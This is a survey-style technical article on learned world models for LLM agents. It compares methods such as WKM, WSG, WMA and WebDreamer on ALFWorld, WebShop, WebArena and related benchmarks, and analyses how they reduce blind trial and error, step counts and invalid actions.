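# Learned world models for LLM agents and their effect on blind trial and error in multi-step tasks

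## World models, agents and wasted exploration

A large language model (LLM) works as an agent when a program lets it act on an environment, which is a system outside the model such as a website, a terminal or a text game. The program shows the model an observation, which is text describing the situation. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and shows the model the result. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. The recorded sequence of actions and observations from one attempt is a trajectory. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines such agents more broadly, as language models that reason, act and interact, but wasted exploration concerns how they act.

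A world model predicts what the environment will do next, given an action and what has happened so far. Most LLM agents don't use one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describe many current agents as "largely reactive", meaning that they go from observation to action at each step without an explicit account of how the environment changes. Researchers hope that learned world models will help agents foresee results and so make fewer pointless moves.

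### One task in ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and one of its tasks reads "put a clean egg in microwave". The first observation lists the furniture in the room but not its contents, so the agent has to find an egg before it can pick it up, wash it at the sink and put it in the microwave. In *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that LLM agents fall into blind trial and error because they lack knowledge about their environment. They print two attempts at the egg task. In one, the agent goes to countertop 1 and sees a credit card and a dish sponge, then goes to countertop 2 and sees another credit card, some pens and a newspaper. It carries on like this and ends with a reward of 0. In the other, which comes from an expert, the agent goes straight to the fridge, opens it, and some steps later puts an egg in the microwave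 for a reward of 1.

A good agent may not find an object in the first place it looks. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which the task is to heat an egg. The agent rightly looks in the fridge first, writing that eggs are commonly there, but finds only a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato.

### Policy and world model in symbols

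Write $u$ for the task instruction, $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action the agent then takes. The history at step $t$ is

$$h_t = (u, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A policy $\pi$ is the part of the agent that maps the history to the next action, and a world model $M$ maps the history and an action to the next observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t).$$

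Li and colleagues write the world model as $\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$, where the hat marks a prediction and $s_t$ is a state that the agent can see, used in place of the history. The two are nearly equivalent as long as the state includes everything relevant that the agent has seen.

Policies and world models both take text in and give text out, so a language model can learn either one from the same trajectories. A policy learns to predict the action, while a world model learns to predict the observation that followed it, a task called next-state prediction. Failed runs are poor examples for a policy to imitate, but they are still useful for training a world model because every step records what an action did.

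### What a world model can foresee

ALFWorld is partially observable because the agent sees only the place where it is standing, and closed drawers hide their contents. Without information about a particular closed drawer, a model can learn only what is likely to be inside, however long it trains.

Suppose a kitchen has ten closed places and the egg is in exactly one of them. An agent that opens them in random order needs 5.5 openings on average. If past trajectories show that the egg is in the fridge 60% of the time and equally likely to be in each of the other nine places, an agent that starts with the fridge needs 3.0 openings on average. Better knowledge of kitchens in general cannot reduce that average to 1. If the egg is not in the fridge, the probability for each other place rises from about 4% to about 11%. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) builds a world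 model on this principle. When the agent asks where an object is, the model returns a list of places ranked by probability, and it rescales the probabilities after each look.

Other results can be predicted from the history almost with certainty. For example, an attempt to put an egg in the microwave will fail if the agent has not picked one up. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) found in *Reflexion* that in failed ALFWorld runs the agent often acts for several steps as if it were holding an object it never picked up. A good world model should eliminate such errors, at least when it predicts one step ahead (over longer sequences its own errors add up). When an object's location is hidden, the model can only improve the order in which the agent searches for it.

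### The test environments

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) contains six types of household task, and an agent gets no credit for completing only part of a task. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 "seen" test tasks set in rooms from the training set with the objects moved around, and 134 "unseen" test tasks set in new rooms.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and a collection of 12,087 written shopping requests. The reward is roughly the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchased product meets, scaled down if the product is the wrong type. A purchase counts as a success only if the reward is 1. The site is deterministic, so the same click on the same page always has the same result, but an agent that has never seen the catalogue still cannot know what a search will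 return.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives an agent tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum, such as finding out whether an unknown material conducts electricity. The tasks take place in a text-based house, and the agent earns partial credit.

WebArena (2023) gives the agent a browser and working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and checks whether the agent achieved the right result. In tau2-bench (2025), the agent handles customer service for businesses such as an airline or a telecom company. A second language model plays the customer, who in the telecom tasks can also act, for instance by changing a phone setting.

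### Agents without a world model

The easiest way to make an agent is to prompt an existing language model. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts two worked examples of an ALFWorld task into the prompt, with short written thoughts between the actions, such as a guess about where an object might be. The best of six ReAct prompts succeeded on 71% of the unseen tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. The average over the six was only 57%, so performance depended a good deal on the examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces ReAct's success to the close similarity between the examples and the test task; even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. Reflexion adds retries. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note on what went wrong, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with the note in its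 prompt.

Imitation learning changes the model itself, usually through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce expert trajectories token by token. Experts seldom make mistakes, so their records contain little about how to recover from them. Shridhar and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a small agent, one on fixed expert recordings and the other by letting it act while an expert supplied the right action for each situation it reached. When the researchers moved both agents to a visual version of the same household, the agent trained interactively succeeded on 19% of seen tasks and 10% of unseen ones, against 6% and 5% for the other. In ScienceWorld, Wang and colleagues found that an agent with 1.5 million parameters, trained by interaction, outperformed a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from expert demonstrations without interacting.

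Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the agent without an expert by rewarding it for completing the task. The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward. Training then makes the outputs in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the outputs in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

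GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, so it reinforces the detours in a successful attempt along with the moves that mattered. If every attempt in the group fails, the group holds no information about how to succeed.

Feng and colleagues compared these methods on the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. The figures are success rates in percent.

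| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| ReAct | 12.8 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 19.5 |
| Reflexion | 21.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |

For small models, then, prompting is a weak baseline, so beating ReAct is limited evidence that a world model helps. Methods without a world model have also improved. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% on ALFWorld for GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 90.1% for its own variant.

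### Measuring blind trial and error

Blind trial and error means acting without a reason to expect progress. Opening the fridge to look for an egg is not blind, even if the egg is elsewhere, but opening the same empty drawer for the third time is. It is hard to observe whether an agent has such a reason, so researchers count things that tend to accompany blind actions.

The simplest count is the number of steps per task. It depends on the step limit and on whether the average includes failed runs, which often last until the limit. RL experiments typically set the limit at 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, but it differs between papers. Step counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

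Another measure is the share of invalid or useless actions. These are easy to count in ALFWorld, which returns "Nothing happens" whenever an action fails or changes nothing. Some researchers report the share of all actions that are invalid or useless, and others report the share of runs with at least one such action. A twenty-step run with one bad action scores 5% by the first method and 100% by the second.

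Repeated actions are the clearest sign that an agent is stuck. Shridhar and colleagues noted that the response "Nothing happens" gives no hint of what went wrong, so an agent that always picks its most probable action tends to repeat the same mistake. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, flags a run if the same action brings the same response more than three times in a row, or if the run exceeds 30 actions. Feng and colleagues measured repetition during RL training by counting how often each situation came up across eight attempts at the same task. Early in training, more than 20% of situations came up at least ten times, so at least one attempt must have returned to the same situation. Late in training, most counts were between six and eight, or about one visit per attempt. RL on task success therefore eventually reduces wandering, even without a world model.

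The remaining measure is the number of real interactions used in training. Feng and colleagues ran eight attempts at each of 16 tasks in every training round, for 150 rounds. That makes 19,200 attempts and, at up to 50 steps each, as many as 960,000 actions in ALFWorld. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses 250 rounds of the same size, or 32,000 attempts. This is practical in a text game, where a round took Feng and colleagues about six minutes on two graphics processors. The operator of a live shop or a customer-service line would be unlikely to accept so many trial interactions.

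The success rate does not directly measure wasted steps. An agent that finishes the egg task in 8 steps and one that finishes it in 45 both count as successes. Retrying can even raise the success rate by adding trial and error. Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, with up to twelve trials allowed per task. A low count of wasted steps can also mislead without the success rate. In WebShop, Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule that searches for the text of the request and buys the first product listed. It wastes almost no steps but succeeds only 9.6% of the time.

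### From Dyna to language models

The idea of learning a model of the environment to act better is much older than LLM agents. In Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, an agent uses each real step both to update its policy directly and to update a model of the environment, which then generates simulated steps to learn from. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Its model predicts only the quantities needed to search through possible moves, not what the board or screen will look like. Dreamer, from the same period, trains its policy almost entirely on rollouts (sequences of steps) that its learned model generates in a compact numerical form.

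Language models made it possible to have a world model without training one. RAP (Reasoning via Planning, 2023) prompts a language model to propose actions and prompts the same model to predict the state after each one, while a tree search decides which branches to follow. The predictions are text, so a person or another model can read and check them. Their quality is limited by what the language model learned in its general training, which may include where people keep eggs but probably not the layout of a particular company's website. This limitation is the reason to train a world model on records from the environment itself.

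A world model trained in this way can help an agent choose each action, either by predicting the outcomes of several candidate actions (lookahead) or by providing some other guidance. This should reduce the number of steps and invalid actions, but it requires extra computation at every step.

A world model can also serve as a simulator for training. The agent practises inside the model instead of the real environment, as in Dyna and Dreamer, so it needs fewer real interactions. If the model differs from the real environment, the agent may learn behaviour that works only in the model.

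The knowledge can also go into the agent's own weights, if the language model that serves as the policy is also trained to predict outcomes. The agent then needs no separate model when it acts and no extra computation per step, but it also produces no explicit prediction that anyone could check beforehand.

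## WKM: advice from a trained knowledge model

The World Knowledge Model (WKM) of Qiao and colleagues is a second language model that advises the agent. Before the first action, it writes task knowledge, a short text on where the required object probably is and the order in which to do things. At each later step, it writes state knowledge, a summary of the agent's progress. The experiments date from 2024 and use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the success rates are now out of date. But the paper also reports the number of steps and invalid actions, which makes it a useful first case.

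### Building the knowledge model

Qiao and colleagues first fine-tune a language model on expert trajectories (3,119 for ALFWorld) to get an ordinary agent. They then have that agent attempt the training tasks again, so each task has both an expert run and an agent run. They treat the expert run as better even if both succeed, because experts often need fewer steps.

The model then reads both runs and writes down what made the difference as task knowledge, $\kappa$. For the task of cleaning a soap bar and putting it in a cabinet, $\kappa$ lists the toilet and the sink as likely places to find the soap and gives five steps, from going to the soap to putting it away.

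To build the state knowledge, the model summarises the situation at every step of each expert run, for example that the agent has cleaned the soap bar and is now checking cabinet 1. Each summary goes into a database with the expert's previous and next actions.

Finally, Qiao and colleagues train two models from the same base with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The knowledge model learns to write $\kappa$ from the task instruction and to write state summaries from the history. The agent learns to act with $\kappa$ in its prompt, which never includes the state summaries.

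### Mixing the advice with the agent's choice

In a test task, the knowledge model writes $\kappa$ once. At each step it summarises the history, and the program retrieves the $N$ most similar summaries from the database, considering only those where the preceding action matches the agent's last one. If $N_a$ of the retrieved records continue with action $a$, then $p_{\text{know}}(a) = N_a/N$. The agent's own $p_{\text{agent}}(a)$ is the probability it gives to the first token of $a$, normalised over the available actions. The next action is

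$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\gamma\, p_{\text{agent}}(a) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{know}}(a)\big].$$

The weight $\gamma$ is 0.4 in ALFWorld, 0.5 in WebShop and 0.7 in ScienceWorld, and $N$ is 3,000.

Suppose an agent has just closed a cabinet while holding the soap bar. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to "put", which will fail because the cabinet is shut, and 0.3 to "go". Of the 3,000 retrieved records, 2,700 continue with "go" and 300 with "put". With a weight of 0.4 on the agent's probabilities and 0.6 on the record frequencies, "go" scores 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66 and "put" scores 0.34, so the agent chooses "go".

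ALFWorld commands begin with a verb, so a mixture over first tokens mostly determines the kind of action and has little effect on where the agent goes. The retrieval is also coarse. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the source of the expert trajectories, reports an average of 10.1 steps per expert run in ALFWorld, so the database should hold about 31,000 records, and each lookup averages over roughly a tenth of them. The database can steer an agent away from an odd move, but it can rarely complete a task on its own. When Qiao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so that the database alone chose the action, success fell to 1.58% on seen tasks and 0% on unseen ones.

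### The three baselines

Qiao and colleagues compare WKM with three other trained agents. One uses negative-aware training (NAT), from *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). NAT fine-tunes a model on both successful and failed trajectories, and adds a sentence to each prompt stating whether the solution that follows is correct. At test time, the prompt always asks for a correct solution. In the original experiments, which covered mathematics and question answering, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 successes averaged 55.9% on maths problems. Adding labelled failures raised the average to 64.6%, and adding the same failures without labels raised it to 63.4%. Failures from a weaker model lowered the average to 52.7%.

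Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), by Song and colleagues, also begins with fine-tuning on expert runs. The agent then attempts the training tasks, and the trainer pairs the better run $e_w$ for each task, usually the expert's, with the worse run $e_l$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on these pairs with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right),$$

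where $u$ is the task, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the agent before this stage. The loss falls as the better run becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from its starting point. One round raised Llama-2-7B from 67.2% to 72.4% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, but further rounds took it below the agent it started from.

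*KnowAgent* (Zhu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) adds written rules to the prompt about which action may follow which. GPT-4 drafts the rules and people filter them. The agent also writes out its path of actions so far, and it trains repeatedly on its own successful runs. Even without that training, the rules raised Llama-2-13B's score on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 9.7% to 38.1%.

ETO is the closest comparison to WKM because both start from nearly the same pairs of runs. ETO uses each pair to adjust the policy directly, while WKM turns each pair into text that a model can learn to write for new tasks.

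### Success rates

The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The ALFWorld figures are success rates in percent, and the others are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fine-tuning only | 63.57 | 69.40 | 56.98 | 52.78 | 50.32 |
| NAT | 64.43 | 68.96 | 61.01 | 57.12 | 50.79 |
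| ETO | 66.84 | 71.43 | 64.09 | 58.17 | 51.85 |
| KnowAgent | 70.44 | 70.72 | 61.28 | 59.32 | 47.24 |
| WKM | 73.57 | 76.87 | 65.48 | 62.12 | 53.62 |

WKM also scored highest in every column with Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, but by only 1 to 3 points over the best baseline. A success rate near 70% on 140 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain any one of WKM's leads on ALFWorld. WKM's lead in all fifteen comparisons is better evidence, although the comparisons share test tasks and training data.

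Qiao and colleagues then tested the system's components, again with Mistral-7B. On the 140 seen ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded on 63.57% (89 tasks) with expert fine-tuning only, 69.29% (97) with task knowledge added, and 73.57% (103) with both task knowledge and the state database. On the 134 unseen tasks, task knowledge raised success from 69.40% to 75.37%, but adding the database led to only two more successes. That is plausible, since the database records situations from the training rooms.

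Comparing good runs with worse ones also helped. When the model wrote task knowledge from expert runs alone, the full system's score fell to 67.19% on seen tasks. Training one model to be both agent and adviser gave 65.46%. The benefit also depended on training the adviser on records from the environment. A prompted adviser gave 65.14% on seen tasks and 67.40% on unseen ones, and the unseen score was lower than the agent's score with no adviser.

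More advice did not always help the agent. When Qiao and colleagues retrained it with the state summaries written into its prompt, success dropped to 65.43% on seen tasks and 66.69% on unseen ones. Leaving out the summaries and keeping only task knowledge gave 69.29% and 75.37%. They conclude that a large amount of extra text hurts the agent more than it helps.

The Mistral-7B adviser also helped a larger agent. Its task knowledge raised GPT-4's score from 44.29% to 50.71% on seen ALFWorld tasks and from 38.05% to 47.01% on unseen ones. Qiao and colleagues could not use the state database here because OpenAI's interface did not provide the token probabilities that the formula needs. Training had evidently given the much smaller adviser some knowledge of ALFWorld's rooms that GPT-4 lacked.

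### Fewer steps or fewer failures?

The soap bar task illustrates the intended effect of the advice. The ETO agent checks a countertop and opens and closes a cabinet before finding the soap on the toilet. It cleans the soap, opens the cabinet, closes it again and then tries to put the soap inside. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", and the agent never recovers. The agent with WKM goes straight to the toilet and finishes the task in seven actions.

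Over the whole test set, WKM had the lowest average step count in all three environments. In WebShop the difference was negligible, at 3.97 steps against 3.99 for ETO. A purchase there takes only a few clicks, so there are few wasted steps to remove. In ALFWorld, WKM averaged 17.66 steps against ETO's 19.82 on seen tasks, and 17.92 against 22.29 on unseen tasks.

These averages include failed runs, so an agent can lower its average simply by failing less often. To separate the two effects, assume that every failed run lasts until the 40-step limit, as failed runs often do. Assume also that the step counts belong to Mistral-7B, the model used for the ablations. If $p$ is the success rate and $\bar{n}$ the average number of steps, the average length of a successful run is

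$$L = \frac{\bar{n} - 40(1-p)}{p}.$$

For WKM on seen tasks, this gives (17.66 − 40 × 0.2643) / 0.7357, or about 9.6 steps. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other methods.

| Method | Average steps, seen | Average steps, unseen | Estimated steps per success, seen | Estimated steps per success, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 23.27 | 23.42 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| ETO | 19.82 | 22.29 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
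| KnowAgent | 18.51 | 24.56 | 9.5 | 18.2 |
| WKM | 17.66 | 17.92 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

On seen tasks, successful runs take about as long with WKM as with ETO or KnowAgent. All three methods are already close to the expert average of 10.1 steps, which leaves little room for improvement. WKM saves 2.2 steps compared with ETO, about 2.0 of them because it fails less often. On unseen tasks, WKM saves 4.4 steps, about 3.0 of them from shorter successful runs. The advice seems to shorten the search mainly in rooms the agent does not know.

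If failed runs stopped after 35 steps on average, the estimates would be 11.4 for WKM and 12.3 for ETO on seen tasks, and 12.8 and 17.2 on unseen tasks. Only the seen-task result is therefore sensitive to the assumption. The methods also succeed on different sets of tasks. If the extra tasks that WKM completes are long, the averages understate how much it shortens each task.

Invalid actions follow the same pattern. Qiao and colleagues measured the share of ALFWorld runs with at least one invalid action. On seen tasks, it was 32.86% for WKM and 34.29% for ETO, a difference of two runs. On unseen tasks, it was 29.85% for WKM, 36.57% for ETO (nine more runs than WKM) and 44.78% for KnowAgent.

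The agent took fewer steps with WKM, but inference took about 2.5 times as long as with the agent alone because of the time spent writing the summaries and searching the database. That may be worthwhile where each real action is slow or risky, but in a text game the extra steps require less computation.

### Reruns with a newer model

WKM's lead shrank when other researchers repeated the comparison. In *MPO*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same methods. On seen ALFWorld tasks, WKM reached 77.1%, the same as ETO and slightly below plain expert fine-tuning at 79.3%. On unseen tasks it was still ahead, with 78.2% against 76.4% for ETO and 71.6% for fine-tuning. WKM's advantage in step counts was also clearest in new rooms.

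*Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with WKM, reports an even smaller difference. With Llama-3.1-8B, WKM scored 77.61% and ETO 78.36%, a gap of one task in 134. The paper's new method, KnowSelf, trains the agent to recognise when it needs help. If the agent's first choice of action on a training step is right, it learns to act at once. If only its second try is right, it learns to reconsider, and if both tries fail, it learns to request stored knowledge. The trained agent requested knowledge for 15% of its actions and succeeded on 84.33% of tasks. Reconsidering alone helped more than stored knowledge alone, so lack of knowledge was not the only cause of bad actions.

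The finding that a small adviser can help a large agent has held up better. Xiong and colleagues' MPO (Meta Plan Optimization) trains an 8-billion-parameter planner to write a general plan for each task. The planner writes five plans for every training task, and an agent tries each plan five times. DPO then trains the planner to prefer the plan with the best results over the one with the worst. With these plans in its prompt, GPT-4o went from 83.6% to 93.3% on unseen ALFWorld tasks, and the average reward per step also rose. But the agent must be able to use the advice, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with the plans than without them.

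### Knowledge without next-state prediction

Qiao and colleagues call WKM a world knowledge model rather than a world model because it can't yet make predictions for a search over possible actions. They leave learning to predict the world for future work. Unlike a world model, WKM never takes a candidate action as input. Its task knowledge depends only on the instruction, and its state summary describes the present. It can't predict what opening the fridge or opening a drawer would reveal, so it can't compare the two actions that way.

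WKM is therefore only indirect evidence about learned dynamics, meaning learned knowledge of how actions change the environment. Its task knowledge contains regularities that a world model would also need, such as where soap tends to be and that washing it requires a sink. The experiments show that a model can learn these from trajectories and that an agent can use them. They do not show whether an agent would benefit more from predictions of the next observation, which text simulators trained on trajectories provide. WKM also cannot update itself from feedback, so its task knowledge stays the same even if the soap is in neither of the places listed there.

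### World State Generator: plans as checkable states

A more recent system also uses a trained adviser, but its advice can change when something goes wrong. It builds on *State-Centric Decision Process* (SDP; Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026). In SDP, a plan is a list of conditions that should become true, such as "the invoice has been submitted for payment", rather than a list of actions. One language model call writes the plan, another chooses actions to reach the next condition, and a third checks the result against that condition. If the condition does not hold, the planner rewrites the rest of the plan.

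All these calls use prompted models. Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *World State Generator*, train a model for the rewriting. The World State Generator (WSG) computes

$$(\hat{s}_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_n) = \text{Propose}(g, c, \tau), \qquad \hat{s}_n = g,$$

where $g$ is the goal, $c$ is the list of conditions already reached, and $\tau$ is the failed condition together with what the checker observed instead. Suppose the agent has found an invoice, but the payment tool rejects it because it is still a draft. A good rewrite keeps the submission in the plan and puts "the invoice has been approved" before it.

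To get training data, Jeong and colleagues built synthetic environments in seven domains, including household-like physical tasks, web search, business tools and mathematics. Programs enforce the rules and check the goals. Three open models with about 30 billion parameters made 226,316 runs in these environments, and in 75.3% of the runs at least one condition failed. The models responded to these failures with 775,180 rewritten plans. Jeong and colleagues kept a rewrite only if the run then reached at least one of its conditions, and dropped those that repeated a failed plan. That left 238,563 examples for supervised fine-tuning. About half come from runs that never reached the goal, so the later part of a training plan may be wrong.

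WSG takes over only after a failure. The original model writes the first plan because adding first plans to the training data made planning worse. The tests compare SDP with a prompted planner against SDP with WSG, using the same base model and limits. None of the seven benchmarks supplied training tasks. Each benchmark has its own metric, scored from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Gemma4-31B, prompted | Gemma4-31B, WSG | Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | Qwen3.6-27B, WSG |
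|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 42.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 35.8 | 44.4 | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use in conversation) | 64.3 | 72.5 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| PlanBench-XL (large sets of tools) | 38.5 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 48.0 |
| REAL (copies of real websites) | 27.7 | 37.3 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| DeepPlanning (shopping) | 48.5 | 59.0 | 29.1 | 51.2 |
| AgentBoard (planning puzzles) | 53.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 |

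The gains range from 3.4 to 31.9 points. The two conditions differ only in who rewrites the plan, so the improvement must come from what happens after a failure. Jeong and colleagues did not compare training on these examples with ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs from the same synthetic environments, so the design cannot show whether the examples teach more.

WSG was also less likely than the prompted planner to respond to a failed condition by rewording it, which is one kind of blind repetition. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, the share of rewrites that did this fell from 28% to 7%, and on REAL it fell from 38% to 19%. Gemma's ScienceWorld runs shortened from 73.6 messages to 43.8, but run length fell in only eight of the fourteen combinations of benchmark and model. It rose with both models on DeepPlanning, and on PlanBench-XL the agents rewrote their plans more than twice as often.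 The prompted planner had been giving up early there, so the extra attempts raised success.

WSG writes the conditions that the agent should aim for. Like WKM, it does not predict what an action will do, so it learns that the invoice needs approval only after the payment tool rejects it. To avoid that first rejected call, the agent would need a model that can predict the result of submitting a draft.

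## WMA and WebDreamer: predicting the next web page before clicking

Two web agents from late 2024 predict the result of an action before taking it. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2024) introduced WMA (World-Model-Augmented), an agent that uses a model trained to predict what an action will change on a web page. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which gets its predictions from a prompted model or, in a later version, a trained one.

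### Propose, predict, score, act

Both agents go through the same procedure at every step. The policy proposes candidate actions $a^{(1)}, \ldots, a^{(k)}$. A world model $M$ describes what each action would change on the current page $o_t$, and a scorer $V$ estimates how much that outcome would help with the task $u$. The agent executes the action with the highest score:

$$\hat{\delta}^{(i)} = M(u, o_t, a^{(i)}), \qquad a_t = a^{(i^*)}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_i V(u, o_t, a^{(i)}, \hat{\delta}^{(i)}).$$

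Suppose the task is to put the cheapest wireless mouse in the cart, and the page shows search results sorted by relevance. The predictions and scores in this table are invented.

| Candidate click | Predicted change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Add to Cart" under the first mouse | The cart contains one mouse for $25 | 0.2 |
| "Sort by price" | The cheapest mouse moves to the top of the list | 0.8 |
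| Name of the first mouse | A page opens with details of that mouse | 0.4 |

The agent clicks "Sort by price". The world model has no access to the catalogue, so its prediction may be wrong, and the list might now start with a $3 mouse pad. This error does little harm because the agent sees the real page and repeats the procedure from there, but a wrong prediction about a "Buy now" button could be expensive.

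WMA samples 20 actions and keeps the three most frequent. WebDreamer instead has a language model remove clearly irrelevant candidates. GPT-4o then rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages the ratings over several predictions.

### Describing the change instead of the page

Chae and colleagues first tested whether language models could already predict what actions do on websites. Using 100 WebArena tasks that people had completed, they gave each model a page and an action and asked it to choose the real next page from two options. The wrong option was a similar-looking page from the same run. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better than the models.

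In a second test, the models had to pick the right action from ten options. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the page each action led to. Those were the real resulting pages, so the test shows how much accurate predictions might help but doesn't measure how well a trained model can make them.

WMA reads web pages as accessibility trees, which list the buttons, links and text on a page and average about 4,000 tokens. Opening a menu changes only a few lines of the tree, so a model trained to predict the whole next page learns mostly to copy the current one.

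Chae and colleagues therefore reduce each recorded step to a description of what changed. An algorithm pairs the elements of the old page with those of the new one so that the total difference in their names, roles and positions is as small as possible. A program uses this pairing to list which elements the action added, deleted or updated. A language model then rewrites the list as prose, which becomes the target.

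On 200 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the agent succeeded on 18.0% without predictions, 22.0% with a world model trained on these descriptions, and 14.5% with one trained on whole pages. The whole-page model therefore seems to have made the agent perform worse.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) partly supports training models to describe changes rather than write whole pages. It tests whether a judge model, shown a prediction but not the action, can tell the real next page from the page a different action would have produced. With predictions from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write whole pages, the judge picked the right page 47.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. With predictions from WebDreamer's trained model, which describes changes, it was right 74.5% of the time. But it was also right 70.2% of the time with WebWorld-8B, which writes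 whole pages. According to Li and colleagues, WebWorld-8B's developers collected 1.06 million real web trajectories, so predicting whole pages may simply require much more data.

### Training the predictor and the scorer

WebArena provides test tasks but no training tasks, so Chae and colleagues had a language model invent 870 instructions. A GPT-4o-mini agent attempted each one several times, and they kept about 14,000 recorded steps. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on these steps to describe how the page would change, given the instruction, the current page and the action.

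The scorer is a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human runs from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on 137 websites. Its target for step $t$ of a run with $n$ steps is $t/n$, so an action scores well if it resembles the later steps of a successful run. This is a crude measure of progress, since a detour in a recording also raises the target. Still, the trained scorer did slightly better than a prompted GPT-4o-mini (13.5% against 12.7% on WebArena).

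Gu and colleagues wanted a world model for the web in general. Their program visited public websites, clicked, hovered and typed more or less at random, and took a screenshot before and after each action. A 72-billion-parameter model described the difference between the two screenshots. They then trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, on the resulting 3.1 million examples to produce a world model called Dreamer-7B.

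### Success rates with the models of 2024

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with and without lookahead. WebDreamer's predictions here come from prompted GPT-4o.

| System and test | Model that acts | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMA, WebArena | GPT-4o | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| WMA, WebArena | GPT-4o-mini | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| WMA, Mind2Web, new tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.3 | 25.4 |
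| WMA, Mind2Web, new websites | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| WMA, Mind2Web, new subject areas | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| WebDreamer, VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| WebDreamer, Online-Mind2Web | GPT-4o | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| WebDreamer, Mind2Web-Live | GPT-4o | 20.2 | 25.0 |

VisualWebArena is a version of WebArena whose tasks require looking at images, and the last two tests use live websites. Success rose in every row, but some of the gains are small, such as five tasks out of 104 on Mind2Web-Live.

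These baselines were weak even then. SteP, an agent that follows human-written procedures, had already reached 35.8% on WebArena with GPT-4. The absolute scores are only of historical interest, but the difference that lookahead made may still hold.

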